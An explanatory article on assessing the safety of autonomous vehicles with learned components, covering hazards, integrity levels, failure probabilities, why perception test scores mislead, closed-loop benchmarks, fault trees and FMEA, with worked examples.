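# Assessing the safety of autonomous systems with learned components at the level of system design

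## What it means to assess safety at the level of design

A system safety assessment systematically examines how a machine could hurt people and whether its design makes such harm rare enough. Engineers have long assessed aircraft, cars and industrial plant this way. Newer machines are harder to assess because they drive, fly or move about without constant human control, and some of their parts learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Assessing such a machine at the level of design means judging the whole machine, from sensors to brakes, by examining how the parts fit together and what evidence exists about each. Tests of the finished product are part of that evidence.

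For example, an automated car might observe the road with cameras, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images. A planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking commands. A runtime monitor (a part that watches another part during operation and can override it) checks that the car keeps a safe distance. If the check fails or a sensor stops working, a fallback takes over with simpler behaviour, such as stopping in the lane. The car's architecture consists of these parts, what each is responsible for, and how data and commands pass between them.

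A real design is close to this sketch. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first "eyes-off" car, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified version of the architecture, radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate chain of parts. Each chain tracks objects and requests emergency braking when something comes too close, and the car brakes if at least two of the three chains request it. The emergency brake acts only when the ordinary driving function, which engineers tune for comfort, has not responded enough, so safety does not depend on that function.

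Judging a car's safety convincingly by counting its crashes would take a large fleet and many years. Knowing the car's architecture reduces the amount of evidence needed, as Werling and colleagues show with a small calculation. Three sensors face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. If the sensors fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote brings the estimated chance of missing a pedestrian down to about 1.1 in 100,000. Without knowledge of the architecture, an assessor would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate. This hundredfold reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which the assessor has to check.

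### The working vocabulary

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, for example a car closing on a stopped vehicle without braking. Aviation texts use the term "failure condition", which Pai (2025) treats as a synonym in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A failed camera is not by itself a hazard, since the car may still drive safely without it. Werling and colleagues leave causes out of their list of hazards because, for most dangerous behaviours of a self-driving car, they cannot rule out any kind of cause in advance.

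The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of stated conditions in which the system should work. For an illustrative traffic-jam system, Werling and colleagues include German motorways by day and night, and tunnels. They exclude rain, construction sites and motorway exits, so the driver has to take over in those conditions. Such limits reduce what the developer has to prove, provided the car detects when it reaches them. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the part that detects fog or rain may itself be learned, in which case it too will make errors.

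A safety requirement is a condition that a part of the system must meet to avoid a hazard or make it rare enough. Engineers first write requirements for the whole vehicle ("the system shall avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle"), then break them down into requirements for sensors, software and brakes.

Each requirement carries an integrity level, which grades how rigorously engineers must develop the part, based on the harm its failure could cause. Cars use ASIL A to D, with D the strictest, but aircraft use DAL A to E, with A the strictest. Industrial equipment uses SIL 1 to 4, and each level limits how often dangerous failures may occur. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours on average at SIL 1, and less than once in 100 million hours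 at SIL 4.

A channel is a chain of parts that can perform a function from sensor to output. In the BMW example, the radar, its tracking software and its distance check form one channel. In a design with a single channel, the loss or malfunction of any part compromises the function. Pai calls this the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety.

Finally, a learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training, together with the processing directly around it. Pai's example is a warning system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxies. A neural network checks each image separately, and a simple rule then confirms a sign once the network has found it in at least six images out of twelve. Pai counts this rule and the preparation of the images as part of the learned component, whereas an earlier analysis of the same system counted the rule as part of the brake controller.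 With Pai's boundary, the learned component can miss very few signs even if its network misses one image in ten.

### Three kinds of cause

An autonomous car may brake hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it. Werling and colleagues mention several possible causes, including a flipped bit in the hardware, a programming error and a wrong classification by a learned component. The braking looks the same from outside in every case, but engineers need to tell the causes apart because they find, count and prevent them by different means.

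A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as corrosion in a lidar connector or wear in a brake motor. Nobody can say when a given part will fail. Across many parts, however, failures occur at a steady rate, which engineers can predict with reasonable accuracy, according to a note in the industrial standard IEC 61508 quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*. In the same discussion, Morgan (2018) thought this definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory, where no part has worn out.

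A systematic design error is present in every copy of the car from the start and remains until someone changes the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. In the car, the distance check might read the speed while another process is halfway through overwriting it. Many systematic errors begin before the code is written. Werling and colleagues attribute a significant share of software faults to poor or incorrect specification of what the system should do.

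A system has a functional insufficiency when its hardware is healthy and its code runs as intended, but the function as designed or trained is not good enough for the situation. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Intensive testing will always turn up cases in which the perception system violates this requirement. Insufficiencies can also lie in the specification. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed still meets all its requirements.

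Car standards handle faults and insufficiencies in separate documents. Werling and colleagues find this split workable when a human driver is there to catch the insufficiencies. They find it unhelpful for a car that drives itself, because the same perception software must both be free of faults and perform well enough, and much of the engineering work for the two is the same.

### Why learned components bring insufficiency to the fore

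Conventional parts have insufficiencies too. A radar, for example, has limited resolution regardless of its software. Insufficiencies are the normal case in learned components because of how engineers specify them. As the National Academies explain, the training examples serve as the specification, in place of the written one a conventional part has. Nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every lidar scan, so the network has to fill the gaps by something like interpolation between the examples it has seen.

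It fills them imperfectly, for reasons the National Academies list. The examples may leave out part of the operating domain. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. People mislabel some images. A network can also learn an accidental pattern. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Repairs to a learned component are also harder to verify. An engineer who finds a race condition in conventional software can remove it and show that it is gone. If a perception model misses a pedestrian, the engineer can add similar images and retrain it, which will probably help, but can't be sure that the model will cope with the next unfamiliar combination of clothing, light and background. Werling and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to applying the older car standard to perception, because engineers following that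 standard are expected to resolve every error they identify.

### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

Most networks in safety-related use stop learning before they are installed. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so if it misses a pedestrian in a certain image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it is given that image. It may therefore seem odd to speak of a probability of failure, since the output isn't random.

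The chance enters through the inputs. Traffic and weather decide which images reach the network, and some of those images are ones it gets wrong. Pai defines the probability of failure accordingly:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is how often x occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 where the network's answer is wrong and 0 where it is right. The sum is therefore the total frequency of the inputs on which the network fails.

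A failure probability for a learned component is meaningful only for a given operating domain, with some account of how often each situation in it occurs. Suppose 95% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, 4% at night under street lamps and 1% at night on unlit roads, and that its detector always succeeds in the first two settings and always fails in the third. Its failure probability is 0.01. If the same car is sold in a rural district where 10% of encounters happen on unlit roads, the probability rises to 0.10, although the network hasn't changed.

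It also gives little information about how misses cluster. Successive video images of one pedestrian are nearly alike, so a network that misses the pedestrian in one image will tend to do so in the next. Pai concedes that the images are not independent. He assumes independence to simplify setting requirements, but warns against relying on that assumption when verifying that a component meets them.

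### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

Older practice treats hardware and software differently. For hardware, engineers take failure rates from databases and experience, combine them in a fault tree (a diagram of which failures together produce a hazard) and compare the result with a target. For software, they set no failure rate. Pai notes that this is deliberate in the aviation guidance, which relies on disciplined development to find and correct errors. The more severe the effect of a failure, the lower the permitted hardware failure rate and the higher the level of rigour for the software.

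The usual justification for assessing software safety at the level of design is that software failures are systematic, so statistics do not apply, but specialists disagree about this. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* states that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the underlying design problems. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that systematic failures do not rule out statistics, because inputs arrive at random even when the program's response to each is fixed. The second argument seems logically right, but the practical objection remains. Measuring a very small probability takes an enormous number of trials, and the result does not show which code needs fixing.

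For conventional software, rigour was a reasonable substitute. A reviewer can trace a line of code to a requirement and ask whether it is correct. This works poorly for learned components, because flawless code can run a network that still misses pedestrians. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues attribute this difficulty to a lack of theory in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar. Engineers can use physical laws to decide what to control and test in hardware, and logical laws to do the same for software, but they have no comparable theory for learned models. Werling and colleagues add that the car industry's guidance on AI does not yet vary its methods by integrity level, so a strict level gives a team little guidance on what to change in training.

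The hardware scheme fits learned components no better, because a neural network does not wear out and no database holds its failure rate. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components, and no agreed way to show that their development was rigorous enough.

Two recent proposals combine elements of both schemes. Pai expects aviation regulators to require a level of rigour and a numerical target for each learned component. Contrary to recommended practice, he also includes the component's malfunction in the fault tree alongside hardware failures. Werling and colleagues rely on rigorous development to address coding errors, describe the remaining performance errors as random quantities, and simulate how much those errors affect the vehicle's behaviour. In both proposals, engineers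 accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, so the architecture has to tolerate its errors.

### The assessment step by step

The National Academies break a safety assessment into eight basic steps, and Werling and colleagues organise their assessment by stage of product development. The table combines the two and lists who usually does each step, though this varies between industries.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
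|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the product | Developer | Intended behaviour, operating domain, acceptable level of risk |
| 2. Find the hazards | Developer's safety engineers | A list of dangerous behaviours, each paired with a situation |
| 3. Rate the risks | Developer's safety engineers | Safety requirements for the whole system, with targets and integrity levels |
| 4. Design the architecture and pass the requirements down | System designers and safety engineers | Requirements on every part, including the learned components |
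| 5. Check redundancy, monitors and fallbacks | Safety engineers, with review by an independent assessor | Known weaknesses and the assumptions that the design relies on |
| 6. Build, train and verify the parts | Development teams and a separate verification team | Parts, with evidence that each meets its requirements |
| 7. Validate the assembled system | Separate validation team | An estimate of the remaining risk, for comparison with the acceptable level |
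| 8. Argue and judge | Developer argues, independent assessor examines, regulator decides where the law requires approval | A safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough) and a decision on it |
| 9. Monitor operation | Developer and operator | Field data, corrections, new restrictions on use |

Step 3 introduces the first numbers. Werling and colleagues use illustrative figures for a stopped vehicle that juts into the car's lane. The car meets this situation about once in 50 hours. If it never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision and one collision in ten would kill someone, giving 0.002 fatal collisions per hour. They allow one fatal collision in a billion hours for this situation, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter out of two million.

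A later step can also lead engineers to revise an earlier one. In another of their examples, the analysis shows that a planned lane-change function needs a failure rate that looks unrealistic for the intended sensors. The engineers advise against the function, the product's owners agree to drop it, and the analysis starts again from the changed definition. Making such a change during design costs far less than making it in a finished car.

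Verification in step 6 checks that engineers built the system correctly, and validation in step 7 checks that they built the right system. The National Academies want a separate team to do both and, for learned components, to specify and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement between their versions suggests that the requirements are valid.

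The independent assessor examines whether the list of hazards is credible, whether the assumptions hold and whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, but does not design anything. The regulator's role depends on the industry. For large aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to show compliance and lets applicants propose another. The burden of proof stays with the applicant. For instance, a manufacturer that wants to reuse an evaluation made for a different rule must substantiate that choice and document it in a certification plan, which it submits to the certification office for approval.

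## Why test scores for the learned component do not settle system safety

Developers usually judge a pedestrian detector by running it on recorded, labelled video and counting its errors. Suppose a test set has 20,000 frames (single video images), 20 for each of 1,000 pedestrians. Two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 1,000 frames, so both have a miss rate of 5%. Detector A misses every pedestrian in one frame, while detector B misses 50 pedestrians in all 20 of their frames and finds the other 950 in every frame.

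If the camera takes ten frames a second, a car with detector A loses sight of each person for a tenth of a second, which hardly matters. A car with detector B drives towards 50 people without ever detecting them. The detectors have equal scores because the scores are calculated per frame, but the danger depends on what a detector misses over a whole encounter. An engineer who assumed that misses were independent would put the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 20 frames at 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶, but detector B misses 1 in 20 pedestrians in every frame.

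Counting missed pedestrians instead of missed frames would reveal the problem with detector B. But clustering is only one of several reasons a system can be unsafe despite a good score, and the others need different remedies.

### What the score leaves out

Errors that lower a test score equally can have very different consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a missed vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Both lower the usual detection score by the same amount. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two estimates of a truck's position that standard measures rate as equally wrong, although one puts the truck farther away than it is, so the car may brake too late. Averages easily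 hide such cases. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, describes tests in which mean precision and recall were above 0.95 but some frames were still highly safety-critical.

Real detectors also make errors in long runs, as detector B does. Kaul and colleagues found one that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames in a row. Another detector reported a non-existent object ahead for 19 seconds. A car that reacted to it would have slowed by 26 km/h unnecessarily, though the braking would have been moderate throughout.

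Other parts of the system can absorb a component's errors. The confirmation rule in Pai's sign detector does this by accepting a sign found in six images out of twelve. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a complete driving system from an open-source lane-keeping model and tested it in 433 simulated scenes. The car ran into something ahead in about 15 scenes. When the researchers removed a hand-written rule that limits speed behind other vehicles, the number rose to 76.

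Downstream parts can also make errors worse. In the same system, the learned model sometimes planned to slow down faster than the brakes allowed. The simulator's controller tried to reach the planned positions by steering instead, which spun the car in 32 of the 433 scenes. The researchers had to add a layer that converts each plan into one the car can follow. A test of the plan alone may miss this problem. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can score well even when a controller would struggle to follow its intermediate points.

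The car's movements determine what its cameras capture next. A heading error of 2° shifts the car 70 centimetres sideways over 20 metres. There, the road looks slightly different from anything in recordings of good driving, so the next error may be larger.

Finally, the test data may not match the operating domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside the detector's operating domain, while rare European signs are inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn them. The model may also fail to learn a sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A test set collected in the same way as the training set will also contain few rare signs, so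 the score will hardly change if the detector misses them all.

Even a well-matched test set can become outdated. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. A car's camera may start to produce blurred images, or the car may drive into thicker fog than its designers expected. The old score was measured under conditions that no longer match those the car drives in.

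### Comparing scores with actual driving

Researchers have measured the gap between test scores and driving performance most thoroughly for models that steer or plan. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images, and its outputs don't affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs move the car, usually in a simulator, and so change the next images.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made an early systematic comparison of networks' test scores with their driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car, varying the training data, network depth and training method. An expert program controlled the speed. For each network, they measured the average squared steering error on recorded driving, then counted how many of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town and weather.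 Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

Two of the networks made similar steering errors but drove very differently. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A brief, large mistake in a bend hardly affects the average error but can put the car off the road. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers improved the test data by disturbing the steering in the recordings, and to 0.77 when they added side-facing cameras. Both changes add views like those a car has after drifting off course.

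Codevilla and colleagues also tried error measures that ignore small deviations, and the best two reached correlations of about 0.65. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, retested these two measures with 82 variants of a newer model on 36 longer routes. Their driving score included collisions and traffic violations, and the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.56. They reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its outputs varied. In their tests with a small radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, however, the unweighted error correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error did.

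A newer type of open-loop test checks what would happen if the car carried out its plan. The NAVSIM benchmark, now the main one for such models, takes a four-second plan and checks whether the car would collide, leave the road or fail to make progress. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared scores of this type with closed-loop results for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.83, whereas the distance between the plan and the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the results. Adding tests from artificial viewpoints up to two metres to either side of the human's path raised the correlation to 0.89. However, these planners received the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the comparison did not cover perception errors.

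*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight models that use sensor data. The models' ranking by NAVSIM score was close to their ranking in closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For the collision part of the NAVSIM score alone, the correlation was 0.45, and the model with the best collision score ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. This is limited evidence against the collision score because all eight models scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on collisions, so small differences determined their ranking. The driving score also penalises slow driving, so a cautious model can lose points without being less safe.

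*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It counts how many turns each model completed out of 269 junction turns taken from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. The table shows the results for the four released models with a current NAVSIM score, along with the overall AlpaSim score (at most 1) that Gao and colleagues measured for *Lao Siji*.

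| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim overall | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | – | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The model with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, drove best in AlpaSim by a wide margin, partly because its developers had trained it there in closed loop. On Odyssey, which none of the models' developers had used, garage still completed at least as many turns as DrivoR, although its NAVSIM score was five points lower. On the turns within NAVSIM, the four models' plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases, under a stricter rule than the simulators applied.

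The *LaWanle* experiments also show how the gap arises. When the researchers placed garage at positions from the human's drive, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames inside junctions. When garage drove by itself, the figure was 12%. The researchers then took junctions that a model normally handled and rotated the car by 4° towards that model's weak side at the entrance. Between a fifth and a third of the turns failed, depending on the model. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Rotating each plan to correct the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plan by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. The models could plan the turns but did not correct their own small errors enough.

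Gao and colleagues cite NavSafe-∞, a benchmark covering 28 kinds of dangerous event. The best of 20 learned models handled 62% of the cases, while a conventional rule-based planner handled 81%. Improvements in open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results on the benchmark. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

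An assessor can use open-loop scores to discard poor models early, but the scores are not enough to choose between good models, because these score close together and their ranking may change once they drive.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the car

Some metrics estimate how much each perception error matters without a full closed-loop test. One approach is to run the planner twice, first with the detected objects and then with the true ones, and compare the two plans. This approach does not penalize an error that leaves the plan unchanged. The result depends on the planner, so engineers have to repeat the comparison when they change the planner. A difference between the two plans also does not directly show how dangerous the error was.

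Kaul and colleagues use physical quantities instead and need no planner. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(d − v·t))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, d is the distance between them and t is the reaction time. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and takes 0.3 seconds to react. If it detects the vehicle at 50 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s², which is mild. At 20 metres it needs 7.3 m/s², not far below the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. At 10 metres it can no longer stop in time. On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen, so engineers could concentrate on the remainder.

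Liao and colleagues check whether the estimated outline of an object covers the real one as seen from the car and is at least as close to the car. They average this measure with a standard detection score. In their earlier closed-loop simulations, the combined metric had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the standard score alone and 0.699 for mean average precision, the most common detection metric.

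These metrics are better guides than plain scores, but they also have gaps. Liao and colleagues point out that their coverage measure does not distinguish between estimates that meet its conditions. An outline that is far too large or far too close gets the maximum score, even if it would make the car brake unnecessarily.

Recorded driving can also understate the danger of a missed object, because the detector under test does not control the recording car. For the vehicle that went unreported for 16 seconds, the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s² and then fell to zero because the recording car slowed down and stopped. A car that relied on the detector might have kept going, and the required braking would have kept rising. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding and ranking errors, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to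 Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a metric that penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible, but says that a good score does not guarantee a safe system, since prediction and planning matter just as much.

### Why component tests are still necessary

If a car hits a pedestrian in a simulated test, the detector may have missed the person, the planner may have misjudged where the person was going, or the brakes may have acted late. Engineers who have not tested the parts separately cannot tell which one was at fault. They also cannot verify that the detector meets a safety requirement, because that requires measuring the detector's own performance.

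Hodge and colleagues treat component tests as a condition for deployment. If a model fails them, the team has to collect more data or revise the requirements.

Tests of the whole system can also hide a weak component. The speed rule in *Lao Siji* prevented most front collisions, but the final result alone would not show how much depended on it. If a later version changed the rule, the collisions could return even if the learned model stayed the same. Overall driving scores can hide weaknesses too. Garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but garage completes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA 68%. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre alongside the total. Rare failures are also difficult to find because driving alone would require an enormous mileage.

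Component tests are harder to apply to an end-to-end system, in which one model maps images to driving decisions. Codevilla and colleagues note that engineers cannot evaluate such a model stage by stage, as they can with separate perception and control modules. An assessor therefore has fewer places to look for the cause of a failure and relies more on closed-loop results for individual manoeuvres.

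### Estimating a component's reliability from the bottom up

Component test results can support a safety argument only if they describe failure in actual use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. The method estimates the probability that a classifier misclassifies an input drawn at random from its actual use.

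The method uses an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and robustness evidence, which shows how often the model goes wrong when an input changes slightly. Many robustness tests check only whether any small change can cause an error. Dong and colleagues want to know what proportion of small changes does so, because some level of risk is acceptable in every practical application and no realistic model withstands all changes.

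Engineers divide the possible inputs into small cells, each containing inputs that closely resemble one another. For each cell c, they estimate how often inputs from it occur, OP(c), and what fraction of those inputs the model misclassifies, λ(c). Like Pai's failure probability, the overall probability of misclassification is a sum, here taken over cells instead of single inputs:

P = Σ OP(c) · λ(c)

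As a simplified example, treat the earlier mix of 95% daylight, 4% lit streets at night and 1% unlit roads as three very large cells. If a pedestrian classifier has error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% in them, its overall error rate is 0.00095 + 0.0004 + 0.002, or about 0.34%. Unlit roads contribute about 60% of that total but make up only 1% of use. A test set with equal numbers of images from each setting would give an error rate of 7%, about twenty times too high for this car.

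Compared with an ordinary test score, the method takes account of where the car will drive and of inputs close to those in the test set. Its result can then feed into an analysis of the whole system, which Dong and colleagues tried out on underwater and ground robots. It rests on several assumptions:

- The operational profile has to be accurate and remain so, since the result changes with the mix of inputs.
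- All inputs in a cell must have the same correct answer, so the cells have to be small enough that none contains both a pedestrian and, say, a similar-looking post.
- The model must not change after training.
- The estimates for the cells must be good enough. This is difficult for camera images, which vary in so many ways that engineers can examine only a small sample of the cells.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the result is a probability for a single random input. That probability would be 5% for both detectors A and B if the test set represented their actual use. To estimate how often the car will fail to detect a person, an assessor still needs to know how the misses are distributed over each encounter and what the rest of the car does while the detector is missing the person.

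## Finding the hazards in a design

Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a detector's errors could hurt someone, and they can begin it on paper before anyone has trained a network. Most of the methods are older than learned components, and they differ in where engineers look for hazards.

Take a car that has a driver but also brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera feeds a learned detector, a radar provides a second view, and a controller brakes if either the detector or the radar reports a person in the car's path.

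### What to write down first

The search starts from a written description of the design. For this car it would cover at least:

- the system boundary: the camera, radar, detector, controller and brakes are inside, and the driver, pedestrians and other traffic are outside;
- the operating domain: town streets, up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain;
- the functions: detect pedestrians, judge whether the car will hit them, and brake if it will;
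- the data flows: ten times a second, the detector sends the controller a list of pedestrians with their positions and speeds, and the radar sends a list of obstacles;
- the control relations: the controller commands the brakes, and the driver can override it with the accelerator.

*Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) shows why even a rough description of this kind matters. In its example of an aircraft engine, the pilot and the autopilot can each send commands directly to the engine controller, or the pilot's commands can pass through the autopilot. In the second arrangement, an autopilot fault could also block the pilot's commands.

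They also want engineers to record what each part assumes about the others, because mismatched assumptions can create a hazard even when no part is at fault. For instance, the detector might report the distance to a pedestrian's centre while the controller treats it as the distance to the pedestrian's nearest point. The car would then stop slightly too late, even though both parts met their specifications.

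A list of functions describes what a car should do but leaves out what it must not do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives the example of a car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement adds that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

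Assessors should examine assumptions as carefully as functions. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, analysed emergency braking in a driverless car. They assumed that the braking system receives predictions of where surrounding objects will move, and they left badly maintained sensors and worn tyres out of scope. They count their assumptions as part of the remaining risk. Assessors should therefore read the assumptions early, especially any that depend on a learned component.

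Even simple categories can cause problems. Sharma and colleagues first sorted obstacles into groups such as vehicles, pedestrians and stationary objects, then realised that wind could blow a dustbin into the road. They decided to call anything that can move "mobile", whether or not it is moving at the time.

### Hazard and risk assessment

ISO 26262, the car standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, starts from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Engineers take each function and ask how the car could behave wrongly: not braking, braking too weakly, braking for nothing. They pair each behaviour with driving situations and rate every pair on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

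- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain);
- exposure, from E1 (the situation is very unlikely) to E4 (highly likely);
- controllability, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard's table then gives the integrity level. It follows a simple pattern when no rating is zero. If the three class numbers add up to 10, the result is ASIL D, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower is graded QM, for "quality management", which means that the ordinary quality process is enough. Plausible ratings for the braking car might look like this:

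| Behaviour | Situation | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake for a pedestrian | Town street, attentive driver | S3, E3, C2 | ASIL B |
| Does not brake for a pedestrian | Town street, no driver | S3, E3, C3 | ASIL C |
| Brakes hard for nothing | Another car close behind | S2, E4, C3 | ASIL C |
| Brakes gently for nothing | Another car at a safe distance | S1, E4, C1 | QM |

Each hazard with an ASIL gets a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path", and the parts that serve this goal inherit the hazard's ASIL. Removing the driver raises the first hazard's ASIL by one level, because there is no longer a driver who can brake.

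The ratings are judgements, and they depend on how narrowly engineers define each situation. If they split "pedestrian in a town street" into lit and unlit streets, the exposure rating for unlit streets may drop to E2, and the hazard's level there from ASIL B to A. The lower level makes some sense for a hardware fault, because a connector is no more likely to break in the dark. But a learned detector may fail mainly on unlit streets, so the rating can drop where the detector is weakest. An assessor should check whether recombining the split situations would raise the hazard's level.

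### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, engineers write one hazard at the top and ask what could cause it. They join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. They repeat the question until they reach events they can count or prevent.

In the example, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian if the controller fails, the brakes fail, or the camera and radar channels both miss the person. Each of these is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of events that produces the hazard. Suppose that the camera channel misses one pedestrian in 100 and the radar channel one in 20, and that the controller or the brakes fail in one encounter in a million. If the two channels miss people independently, the probability of the hazard per encounter is about

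0.01 × 0.05 + 0.000001 = 0.000501

or roughly 1 in 2,000. A tree with only the controller and brake failures in it would give one in a million, which is about 500 times too low.

Unneeded braking requires a separate fault tree. Because either channel can trigger the brakes, an OR gate joins their false alarms. If the camera channel raises one false alarm in 10,000 km and the radar channel raises two, the car brakes unnecessarily three times in 10,000 km. Adding the radar makes missed pedestrians 20 times rarer but triples the unneeded braking, and engineers who draw only one of the trees will see only one of these effects.

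With a learned component, the weak point is the event at the bottom of the tree. "Detector misses the pedestrian" is a valid event, and Pai's tree for the aircraft sign detector contains a similar one, but such an event doesn't specify which pedestrians the detector misses or why. The tree also contains only causes that somebody has thought of.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction, from the parts to the hazard. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes. The analyst divided the system into parts and stated the function of each. For every part, he listed how it could fail, with the cause and the effect on the car. He then gave each failure three scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied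 them:

risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

"Detection" here means finding the defect through reviews and tests during development. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the highest value in the analysis. Engineers normally use the ranking to decide where to add tests or protections.

Object detection scored 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and only one of the 21 entries scored lower. The recorded effect was that the driver gets no warning, although the automatic brake depends on the same detection. The low third score also implies that testing would easily find the cause. For a learned pedestrian detector, 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 would be easier to defend and would put it level with the top entries. An assessor should check the effects column before relying on the ranking.

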